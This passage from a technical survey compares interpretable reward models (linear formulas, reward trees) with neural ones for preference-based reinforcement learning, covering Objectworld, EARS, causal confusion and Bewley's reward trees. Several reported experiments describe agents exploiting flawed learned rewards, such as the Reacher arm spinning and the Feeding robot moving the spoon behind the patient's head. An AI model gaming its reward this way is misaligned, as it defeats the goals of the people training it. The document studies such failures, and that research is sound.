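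The available operators determine which expressions a symbolic reward can use. With only addition, subtraction and multiplication, every expression is a polynomial. Polynomials are continuous, so near a threshold they have the same error of half the jump. Adding a comparison operator removes this problem but gives the search more expressions to try.

The number of possible symbolic formulas grows quickly with their length. Suppose a formula can use four binary operators and five input variables. If it contains three operators, there are 5 ways to arrange them, $4^3$ ways to choose them and $5^4$ ways to fill in the variables, which gives 200,000 expressions. If it contains six, there are about 42 billion. Many of these are duplicates, such as $x + y$ and $y + x$, but the count leaves out numerical constants, which the search also has to fit. So even when a class of formulas contains the true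 reward, the search may miss it and return a poor one. A linear formula can represent fewer rewards but is much easier to fit, because every local minimum of the preference loss in the weights is a global one. Searches for formulas and code, including those carried out by a language model, therefore need their own experiments.

The input variables limit a reward model's accuracy, whatever operators it uses. If two states have identical inputs but true rewards of 0 and 1, any function of those inputs gives both states the same value, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. For instance, a model whose only input is the current state cannot penalise a controller for reversing an earlier decision, because that depends on the previous state.

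### Input features

All the limits above depend on the input features. A linear formula can represent the joint condition if $c = ab$ is an input, and a tree can represent the gradual reward if $x_1 + \dots + x_d$ is an input. In the extreme case, the true reward is itself an input feature $x$, and the formula $r = x$ is exact.

The accuracy and readability of an interpretable reward can both depend largely on who designed its features. A formula with three weights is easy to read only if a person also understands the three quantities it weights. If a neural network computes those quantities, the network is also part of the reward.

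A comparison with a neural baseline best isolates the effect of readability on accuracy when both models receive the same inputs. If the network gets raw observations and the formula gets carefully designed features, those features give the formula an advantage. If the network gets all the information but the formula's designer left out an important quantity, the network has the advantage.

Neural networks can also learn their own features, which the readable forms can't do without help.

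### Linear and nonlinear rewards learned from demonstrations

The early experiments on what linear rewards can't represent used demonstrations, not preferences. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert takes a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so better paths are more likely but the expert sometimes errs. When there are only two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Ziebart and colleagues' original 2008 method used a linear reward.

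*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the linear formula with a Gaussian process. The process predicts a state's reward from its similarity to a set of reference states, and learns how much each feature should count towards similarity. A person can read these feature weights to see which features matter, but not how the features combine.

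Their main test was Objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects in random places. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object of colour 2, negative if only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. The learner received the distance to the nearest object of each colour, either as numbers or as many yes/no features such as "closer than 5 cells".

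This is a joint condition like the drone's. If the two nonzero rewards are +1 and −1, the interaction term is $1 - (-1) - 0 + 0 = 2$, so any linear formula must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. The yes/no features don't help, since each depends on one distance and a weighted sum of them still has an interaction term of zero. The formula "0.5 if an object of colour 2 is near, −0.5 otherwise" ignores colour 1 and is never wrong by more than 0.5.

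Levine and colleagues gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 demonstrations of 8 steps, and repeated each test on 8 random grids. They scored each learned reward by the regret of its optimal policy, and also tested it on four new grids. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian process consistently did as well as the true reward. The linear method improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than the Gaussian process, especially when the features were plain distances. A penalty that favoured few nonzero weights narrowed the gap but did not close it.

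In a second task, a car on a three-lane highway should go as fast as possible, but must not exceed twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle, so the reward for speed depends on the distance to the police. With yes/no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the highway where it had learned, but much better on new highways. On a single highway, a linear reward can apparently use other features in place of the true condition, and these fail when the cars are in different places. The Gaussian process also outperformed the earlier methods when people, rather than a program, provided the demonstrations.

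Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are difficult for linear rewards, and they expect the linear method to perform comparably when the features already form a good linear basis. In their experiments, linear maximum entropy beat several other methods, including two that can build nonlinear rewards but assume a perfect expert. Modeling the expert's mistakes realistically sometimes helped more than using a more flexible reward.

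*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) represents the reward with a neural network that has two hidden layers. In each round of training, the algorithm computes the policy for the current reward and how often that policy would visit each state. It then adjusts the network to raise the reward of states the expert visits more often than the policy does, and to lower the reward of states the expert visits less often. With no hidden layers, this is the original linear method, so the two differ only in the form of the reward.

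On Objectworld, with 30% of the demonstrated actions random, the linear reward again failed to capture the pattern. The network matched the Gaussian process but needed more demonstrations to do so. When Wulfmeier and colleagues added irrelevant colours, the network overfitted slightly more. This is typical of a large model class, which has less approximation error but more estimation error.

They then designed a harder task, Binaryworld, where each cell is randomly blue or red. The features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 square around the agent. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are blue and zero otherwise. No set of linear weights can express this, because one more blue cell raises the reward when it is the fourth, lowers it when it is the fifth and raises it again when it is the sixth. The network reconstructed the reward accurately.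 The Gaussian process assumes that similar squares have similar rewards, so its reward was too smooth, and it was inaccurate for squares it had not seen.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested a method that builds its reward from "and" combinations of features, which is close to a readable form. It did poorly, and they calculate that it would need $2^9 = 512$ combinations to model the reward accurately. A tree would do little better. Unless it checks every cell, it cannot distinguish a square with four blue cells from one with three or five, so each of the 252 squares with exactly four or five blue cells needs its own leaf.

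But the reward has a short exact description as a program:

```
n = number of blue cells
if n == 4: reward = +1
if n == 5: reward = -1
otherwise: reward = 0
```

A tree with three leaves represents Objectworld exactly. It splits on whether colour 1 is within 3 cells and, if so, on whether colour 2 is within 2. These experiments show that linear formulas lose accuracy on joint conditions and that "and" rules lose accuracy on counts. But at least one short readable model can represent each true reward, so the experiments don't show that every readable form would have been less accurate than the network. Neither paper tested whether a learning algorithm would have found those models from demonstrations.

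Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained a five-layer network without prepared features, giving it only the objects present in each cell. It needed more demonstrations than the network with prepared features but approached its performance. They note that it could not have done better, because the prepared features in these toy tasks are exactly those that define the reward.

Nonlinear reward models can fail too. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) later compared methods on an Objectworld grid of size 10, where both the linear method and a nonlinear Bayesian method completely failed to learn the reward. The deep network overestimated the reward in various places and tended to give negative rewards to states that the demonstrations rarely visited.

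### Linear rewards over designed features

Despite these results, researchers still propose linear rewards because the features can handle the difficult part of the task. In two papers from 2026, people or language models design these features for each task.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a description of a task and ask repeatedly why each objective matters. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" reduce to minimising time, which they measure as trip duration. They measure cost and passenger comfort separately. The reward is a weighted sum of these measurements.

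Shi and Knox defend their choice of linear rewards with Ng and Russell's 2000 argument that such rewards are necessary for efficient computation and generally sufficient, because the features can contain any nonlinearity. They add that linear rewards are interpretable and that their method for choosing questions works only with them. If a person prefers a trip that is 10 minutes shorter to one that is 5 dollars cheaper, then $10\,w_{\text{time}} > 5\,w_{\text{cost}}$, which rules out all weight combinations on one side of a line. The method picks each question so that either answer removes a large part of the remaining weights. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and only logarithmically with the precision required.

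Each question in this procedure cuts through the middle of the remaining region, so some weights remain possible whichever answer the person gives, and the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but the procedure would also converge on a set of weights for a person whose true preferences are not linear, and nothing in the answers would reveal that no linear formula fits. For the drone operator who wants both conditions at once, it would return a formula that gives partial credit, unless the designer had already included the joint condition as a feature. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so they offer no comparison with a neural reward.

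*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) reports experiments on EARS, a method that learns a reward without any data from the environment. Two language models, acting as a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of features as Python functions. EARS then generates pairs of hypothetical trajectories, described only by their total for each feature, and collects preferences between them.

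Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume a linear reward to make this step possible. For a linear reward,

$$\sum_t w \cdot \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \sum_t \phi(s_t),$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of feature values at step $t$, so the feature totals determine the return. With a joint condition they don't. If the drone is close on 5 of 10 steps and has the aircraft in view on 5 of 10, the true return could be 5 if these are the same steps, or 0 if they are different ones.

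The EARS experiments used simulations of pandemic regulations, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two true rewards for each. These rewards are not linear in the raw observations. One pandemic reward penalizes any change of rules and also penalizes tightening the rules while infections are low, which is a joint condition. A linear formula can represent these penalties only if one of the Python functions computes them.

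EARS depended heavily on the designed features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the learned and true rewards agreed in ranking 500 trajectories, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the two insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 with the designed features, but 0.44 and 0.07 with the raw observations. Some of this difference comes from which comparisons the method asked for rather than the form of the reward, because with raw observations it wasted comparisons on irrelevant variables.

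They also compared EARS with two neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. EARS needed far fewer preferences than the first network and tended to match or beat the second. This is weak evidence that a linear reward loses no accuracy, because the models had different inputs. EARS had its designed features, while the networks worked from environment observations. The first network received every step of a trajectory at once. In the pandemic task, that means 192 steps of up to 312 variables each, or roughly 60,000 inputs, and the network had only a limited set of trajectories to learn from. The second network received only the totals over a trajectory, so it could rank trajectories but not supply the reward for a single step.

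The networks had one advantage, which was that they learned from real trajectories produced by training a policy on the true reward. But the simulated teacher that answered EARS's questions was a model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted to rank the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. This teacher ranked trajectories by their totals for the designed features, so its preferences could hardly depend on anything those totals leave out.

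When a language model answered the questions instead, using a detailed description of the goal, the results varied more. On the traffic reward that drops to zero after a collision, EARS scored 0.20, and a reward program that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.17. The features, the answers and the linear form could each have caused EARS's low score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no policies on any of these rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of compute, so the scores measure how well a linear reward ranks trajectories, not how an agent trained on it would behave.

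## Does a model that predicts preferences better yield a better policy?

A reward model that ranks outcomes accurately often helps an agent. But the agent searches for whatever the model ranks highest, so a mistake at the top of the ranking harms the policy far more than one in the middle.

Suppose an agent can choose among ten outcomes whose true values are 0 through 9. These form 45 pairs. One model ranks the outcomes correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It misranks only the nine pairs that include this outcome, so its preference accuracy is 36/45, or 80%, but the agent picks the outcome worth 0. Another model ranks the best outcome first but reverses the order of the other nine. It correctly ranks only the nine pairs that include the best outcome, so its accuracy is 20%, but the agent picks the outcome worth 9.

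The comparison changes if only $k$ of the ten outcomes, drawn at random, are available to the agent. The 80% model leads the agent to the best available outcome unless the worst of the ten is available, which has probability $k/10$. The 20% model does so only if the best of the ten is available, which also has probability $k/10$. With two options, the success rates are 80% and 20%, matching the preference accuracies because the accuracy test is also a choice between two outcomes. With five options, both rates are 50%, and with all ten, they are 0% and 100%. Preference accuracy therefore predicts the policy's success less well as the agent gets better at searching.

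### Worst-case error and average error

A learned reward that is close to the true reward everywhere does guarantee a good policy. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any step, and a run lasts $H$ steps without discounting. Let $G(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat G(\pi)$ its return under the learned reward. These differ by at most $\varepsilon H$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one, then

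$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) = \big[G(\pi^*) - \hat G(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat G(\pi^*) - \hat G(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat G(\hat\pi) - G(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The outer brackets are at most $\varepsilon H$ each, and the middle one is at most zero because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon H$. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and 200 steps, the regret is at most 20 out of a possible return of 200. The regret can reach 20 if one policy truly earns 0.55 per step and another 0.45, because the model may give both 0.50 and the agent may choose the worse one. If training stops short of the best learned return, that shortfall adds to the bound.

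The drone that had to be close to its target and keep it in view lost 40 by trailing far behind, which is within this bound. The best linear formula was wrong by 0.25 on every step, so the bound over 100 steps is 50.

Training on preferences controls only the average error over the training data, which is a much weaker guarantee. A model with an average error of 0.05 could be exactly right on 95% of the data and wrong by 1 on the rest. If the model assigns those states a reward of 1 when their true reward is 0, and the agent can stay in them, the agent collects 200 in learned reward and 0 in true reward.

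The size of this risk depends on how far the agent moves from the data. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. Then the model's error on the policy's return is at most $C H$ times the average error. An agent that spends all its time in states that make up 5% of the data has a $C$ of 20, so the limit is $20 \times 200 \times 0.05 = 200$, which is too loose to rule out any possible error. If the agent reaches a state that the data never covered, $C$ is infinite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a statistical approach and likewise concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because the reward model also has to be reliable wherever optimisation leads the policy.

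### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how often this happens with neural reward models. In a simulated task called Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

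For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and had it choose random actions between 0% and 100% of the time to produce trajectories ranging from expert to random. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of these trajectories and fit a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to the labels. They then trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

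| Task | Preference accuracy on test pairs | True return: learned / true reward | Success rate: learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In Reacher, the learned reward gave a total of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the policy that reached the target. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, so the training algorithm was not at fault.

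The Reacher arm folded up and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network learned to give a small reward for speed, and the agent spun the arm much faster than it had spun in the comparisons. In Feeding, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Both are cases of causal confusion, where a model rewards something that accompanies the desired outcome in the data but does not cause it.

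More comparisons did not reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. But in Feeding, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 97.6% and the return improved from −153 to −27. When Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect teachers, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Similarly, in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the least accurate of eight strong reward models produced the best language model, though by a small margin.

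*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem with a more controlled test. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons for each task the larger cube was always the same colour. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. For the task of picking up the cube, a standard neural reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. With camera images as input it fell from 83% to 17%, so the model usually preferred the wrong cube. They then attached the same written reason ("the cube is larger") to every simulated comparison, and a method that uses such reasons raised accuracy on the test without camera images to 82%.

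Their results also give some reason to be less pessimistic than Tien and colleagues. In the colour-swapped environment, the reward models that predicted preferences more accurately there generally yielded better policies. Preference accuracy can therefore help predict policy quality if the test pairs resemble the situations the agent will face. But these agents learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and the learned reward only labelled them, so the agents had less opportunity than the Reacher arm to find unrecorded behaviour.

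Some methods collect new comparisons while the policy trains instead of using a fixed dataset, as Christiano and colleagues did. These comparisons correct the reward model in the states the current policy visits. But good performance by that policy doesn't show that the final reward is correct. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that many studies evaluate only agents trained alongside the reward. They studied failures in new policies trained on the finished reward.

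### Are smaller models safer to optimise?

A small reward model has fewer ways to fit coincidences in the data, so it might be safer to optimise even when it predicts preferences a little worse. Some of Tien and colleagues' results support this. They compared their usual network with a larger one, which had three hidden layers of 256 units, by measuring each network's EPIC distance from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

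Their policies give weaker support. In Feeding, with the largest dataset, policies improved steadily as the network grew. In Reacher, they improved at first, then became worse than the smallest network's policy. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to produce worse policies, but their validation accuracy was also lower, so this was ordinary overfitting, detectable with a held-out test.

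All of these models were neural networks, and even the smallest had more than 8,000 weights between its hidden layers. The experiments do not test whether a tree with ten leaves or a formula with three weights is safer. In some control experiments, reward trees had lower preference error than neural networks but led to higher regret, so a readable model's accuracy on held-out pairs can also overstate how well it works for training a policy.

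Even the smallest model can learn the wrong reward when two features are correlated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a linear reward over two normally distributed features of a language model's answers, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. If the features have correlation $\rho$, they favour different answers in a share

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

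of all pairs. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 14%, and only these pairs contain information about the relative weights. Suppose the person cares only about truthfulness. A formula that puts all its weight on instruction-following would still rank 86% of pairs correctly, and an agent trained on it would have no reason to be truthful.

A linear formula also has no upper limit, so if it gave Reacher's arm a small bonus for speed, the bonus would keep growing as the arm spun faster, as it did with the network. A reward tree gives a constant value beyond its last threshold, so the agent could gain nothing by spinning faster than that. But the tree might still assign its highest reward to the leaf for fast spinning.

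The stronger argument for a readable model is that people can notice its mistakes. In the cube task, a linear formula might put weight on colour, but the designer could see that term and delete it. Tien and colleagues needed saliency maps to find out why the arm was spinning. The designer still has to recognise the feature as irrelevant, which is easy for a cube's colour but harder for truthfulness and instruction-following, since people may want both.

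A readable model with few inputs can also prevent confusion by leaving out irrelevant features, but it may leave out important ones too. Removing the features that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved the policies in Reacher but did not help in Feeding, where the misleading quantity was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward uses. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model, the success rate in Feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

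The Itch Scratching task shows that a well-chosen feature can matter more than the size of the model. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed to detect a scratch, but it never learned the joint condition, even with more data and capacity. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. A designer building an interpretable reward would probably include such a feature from the start.

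### Correct rewards that are slow to learn from

A policy can also turn out badly when the reward model is right, as Gleave and colleagues pointed out. Tien and colleagues found this in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Their reward model, trained on 52,326 comparisons, reached 99.7% validation accuracy, but the policy trained on it earned 1,237, compared with 3,447 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. The learned reward was also higher for the policy trained on the true reward (816) than for the one trained on the learned reward (191), so Tien and colleagues blamed the reinforcement learning run.

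Some rewards make such failures more likely. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes that a reward that exactly matches a task's true aim is often sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An agent gets no information from such a reward until it first succeeds. If success takes 20 correct choices between two actions, and any error ends the attempt, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Experts therefore often design a dense reward by trial and error, which gives feedback on most steps, and use it instead of the true one.

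Potential-based shaping can let an agent choose the best action by comparing immediate rewards, without changing the best policy. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor and receives 10 for a final action at the end, with a discount of 0.95. Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be the best return obtainable from state $s$. This is 9.025 two moves before the final action, 9.5 one move closer and about 8.57 one move further away. A step towards the goal has a shaped reward of $0.95 \times 9.5 - 9.025 = 0$, and a step away has $0.95 \times 8.57 - 9.025 = -0.88$. The original reward is 0 for both steps.

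This may explain why a learned reward sometimes trains a better policy than its similarity to the true reward suggests. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) compares its own method, SARA, with a standard preference model on a simulated hopping robot, using recorded data that included many expert trajectories. SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.55 with the environment's reward, compared with −0.09 for the standard model, but the standard model trained the better policy. The paper suggests that this is because, with good data, a reward learned from preferences can be easier to learn from than the environment's reward.

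An incorrect reward can even speed up learning because of its error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient algorithms, which developers use to train language models. In the simplest case they consider, an output's score, which determines its probability, grows at a rate equal to

$$\text{probability of the output} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{the current average reward}).$$

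Suppose a language model gives a useless answer 89.9% of the time, a mediocre answer 10% of the time and an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.051. Training raises the model's score for the mediocre answer at a rate of $0.1 \times 0.449$, or 0.045, and its score for the excellent answer at $0.001 \times 0.949$, or 0.00095, which is about 47 times slower. The model therefore moves towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, only the excellent answer's score grows.

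By the same formula, errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces have little effect at first. This is guaranteed only if those outputs start with a probability below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models, versions of preference accuracy that weight errors by their harm to training usually correlated better with the final model's performance than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

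Readable rewards often give little guidance between their thresholds, as with the drone's three-leaf tree. Differentiable decision trees have the same problem when their argmax output is the reward, because it changes only in jumps, while their soft output changes gradually. With the same training budget, a reward that changes in jumps may produce a worse policy than a smooth neural reward, even if the same policy is optimal for both.

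### The trade-off between sparse and informative rewards

Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this conflict into an optimisation problem. They use the number of states with a nonzero reward as a measure of how hard the reward is to interpret. A teacher knows the original reward, which is nonzero only at the goal, and the best policies under it. The teacher then designs a new reward $R$ that may be nonzero only at the goal and in a set $Z$ of at most $B$ other states:

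$$\max_{|Z| \le B}\ \max_R\ I(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \delta(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is an optimal policy under the original reward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return under the new reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The constraint applies in every state to every action that was not optimal under the original reward. The margin $\delta(s)$ is the smallest loss that any such action causes under the original reward. The constraint guarantees that every policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one. The size of each reward value must also stay below a fixed limit.

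The informativeness $I(R)$ measures how soon the reward shows that an action is wrong. Let $\delta_h(s,a)$ be the lead of the best action over action $a$ when we count only the immediate reward and the next $h$ steps, and let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be the full loss from $a$ under the original reward. Then

$$I(R) = -\sum_h \sum_s \sum_a \max\big(0,\ \delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $a$ runs over the non-optimal actions. The highest possible value is 0. Shaping with the best return as the potential reaches it, as the corridor shows: the full loss from a wrong step is 0.88, and the agent sees all of it immediately. But this shaping gives most states a nonzero reward. The original reward has the fewest nonzero values and tells a distant agent nothing. The budget $B$ sets a point between them. For a given set of states, the best reward values are easy to compute, and a greedy algorithm builds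 the set by adding whichever state improves $I(R)$ the most.

Devidze and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks. In one, an agent crosses four rooms on a grid of 49 cells, and only one action in one cell earns a reward. They first placed rewards by hand in five important cells, with +1 for the best action and −1 for the others. The agent then behaved suboptimally. When their method chose the values for the same five cells, the problem disappeared. The method did about as well with three cells it selected itself. In the other task, an agent on a line must pick up a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn from the original reward, but learned much faster with nonzero rewards in five of 40 groups of states besides the goal. The method gave a large reward for picking up the key, which a person can easily understand.

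These results show that a few carefully placed rewards can recover much of the speed of dense shaping on small tasks. However, the teacher has to know the best policy in advance, which is what an agent normally uses a reward to find. The method therefore can't replace learning a reward from preferences. It could rewrite a learned reward only after somebody had solved the task under that reward, and the new version would preserve any mistakes in the original.

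Counting nonzero values is also an imperfect measure of readability. The drone formula is nonzero almost everywhere, but a person can read its two terms. If a potential has a short formula, such as minus the distance to the target, the shaped reward can be dense, informative and readable. The best return rarely has such a formula, so a designer who wants the most informative shaping possible still faces the trade-off.

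*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, has a table that classifies types of reward by whether they preserve the best policy, are interpretable and are informative. The table marks structured rewards, such as those based on logic, as interpretable only. The text places preference-learned reward trees in this group and says that they guarantee neither of the other two properties. A particular tree could still be informative, because the classification covers only what the form guarantees.

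How informative a reward is also depends on what the agent already knows. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the 2021 criterion for ignoring the agent's current policy, and proposes redesigning the reward as the agent learns while keeping its structure simple. In that dissertation's version of the key task, the structure is a small tree. Each reward can be simple enough to read, but understanding what shaped the final policy requires reading the whole sequence of rewards.

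## How do reward trees compare with neural networks on control tasks?

Tom Bewley and co-authors trained agents on reward trees in three papers. Bewley and Lecue compared these agents with agents trained on the true reward, but not with agents trained on a neural reward model. Bewley and colleagues added that comparison on three simulated aircraft tasks, and a 2023 paper reports the same experiment. The neural networks led to better policies on all three tasks, though the margin depended on the task and on the rule for growing the tree.

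### From preferences to a tree in four stages

Gradient descent can't fit the thresholds of an ordinary tree, because a small change to a threshold usually moves no recorded step to a different leaf, so the loss doesn't change. Kalra and Brown avoid this problem by using differentiable trees. Bewley and colleagues keep ordinary trees and fit them in four stages.

The first stage estimates the return $g_i$ of each recorded run by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons between runs. Bewley and colleagues then rescale the estimates so that their standard deviation equals the average run length, and shift them so that either the lowest or the highest is 0. This makes all rewards positive or all negative, which matters when a run can end early. An agent that earns a positive reward on every step has a reason to prolong the run, so a landing task that ends when the aircraft reaches the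 runway uses negative rewards.

The second stage turns these estimates into rewards for the leaves. If run $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, each step receives an equal share of the estimate, $g_i/T_i$. The reward of leaf $\ell$ is the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\; g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}},$$

where $n_{i\ell}$ is the number of steps that run $i$ spends in the leaf.

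Suppose the drone operator watches three four-step flights, A, B and C, and prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. By symmetry, the estimate for B lies halfway between those for A and C. After rescaling, the estimates are 8, 4 and 0, with a sample standard deviation of 4. The tree has the same three leaves as in the earlier drone example: "low" (below 50 m), "near" (at least 50 m up and within 20 m of the target) and "far" (at least 50 m up and more than 20 m from the target).

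| Flight | Estimated return | Share per step | Steps near | Steps far | Steps low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The near leaf contains three steps from A, one from B and one from C, so its reward is $(3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/5 = 1.4$. The far leaf gets $(1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/5 = 1.0$, and the low leaf gets 0. Adding these rewards over each flight gives predicted returns of 5.2 for A, 4.4 for B and 2.4 for C, so the tree ranks all three pairs correctly.

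Giving each step an equal share of the credit is crude. If the operator disliked flight C only because it flew low, its one step near the target still counts as 0 and lowers the reward of the near leaf from 1.75 to 1.4. Over many flights such errors partly cancel, unless some harmless behaviour regularly accompanies good or bad flights. Bewley and Lecue first tried fitting the leaf rewards by least squares, but this gave extreme values to leaves that only an especially good or bad run had visited, even for a single step.

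The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf. It tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold midway between two recorded values, and keeps the split that removes the most preference errors, counting ties as errors. Suppose the tree so far only tests whether the distance is below 20 m, and flight C was further away than that during its two low steps. Flights B and C then each have one near step and three far ones, so they tie whatever the leaf rewards are. A test on altitude separates them and removes the error. Growth stops when the tree has 100 leaves or no single split helps, so the search can miss two splits that help only in combination.

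Bewley and Lecue's original reward trees used the CART rule, which chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the estimates within leaves. This rule is much faster, but a split can reduce variance without correcting any preference. Bewley and colleagues also tried splits that reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, and found that they were far slower and tended to overfit.

The fourth stage prunes the tree. It removes one test at a time until a single leaf is left, and then picks the tree from this sequence with the lowest value of

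$$\text{preference error} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

Bewley and colleagues plot preference error as a share of all comparisons. On that scale, their $\alpha$ of 0.005 means that with 1,000 comparisons, an extra leaf has to correct more than five wrong predictions.

The four stages can run while the agent learns. After each run, the teacher compares that run with a few random earlier ones, the four stages produce a new tree, and the agent uses that tree as its reward for the next run. Bewley and Lecue kept extending the existing tree, but the later version regrows it from scratch each time because extending it locked in poor early splits.

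### Tests with synthetic and human preferences

Bewley and Lecue used four tasks. In Pendulum, an agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it lands a craft gently on a pad. In FoodLava, it moves through a small maze with a region to reach and a region to avoid. In RoboCar, it drives a car around four obstacles to a goal. They trained each tree on 600 to 620 comparisons, which they estimate at about an hour of human work.

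One agent first trained on the true reward. A program then compared pairs of its recorded runs using that reward, and five new agents trained on a reward tree fitted to these comparisons. On Pendulum and RoboCar, the new agents ended with a true return indistinguishable from the original agent's, and on LunarLander and FoodLava it was slightly lower. The nine-leaf FoodLava tree gave its highest reward to a region that extended slightly below the food, where some agents stopped. Overall performance was similar when the compared runs came from the new agent's own training.

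Bewley and Lecue then replaced the program with 62 people, who each compared ten pairs of videos per task. On Pendulum and LunarLander, the agents did only slightly worse than with synthetic preferences. On FoodLava and RoboCar, the learned rewards were wrong. In FoodLava, most recorded runs that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so equal credit gave the whole upper third a high reward, and the agent had no reason to continue to the food.

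The RoboCar tree rewarded the car for reaching the goal, but also for facing away from it when it was far off. In many successful runs the car had first detoured around an obstacle, whereas in many failed runs it had driven straight at the goal and got stuck. The tree's error is an example of causal confusion, which Tien and colleagues also found in their experiments, but Bewley and Lecue could find its source by reading the tree's tests.

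In the last experiment, one of the two researchers gave about 600 preferences while the agent trained. When they stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes, the agent kept scoring well on the tree while its true return slowly fell. The LunarLander tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of preferences over 300 episodes of FoodLava and 190 of LunarLander, the agents' true return almost matched that of agents trained on the true reward. The new LunarLander tree penalised fast descent, but the LunarLander agent trained for only ten more episodes after the reward was fixed, so this only weakly tests whether the finished tree would withstand further optimisation.

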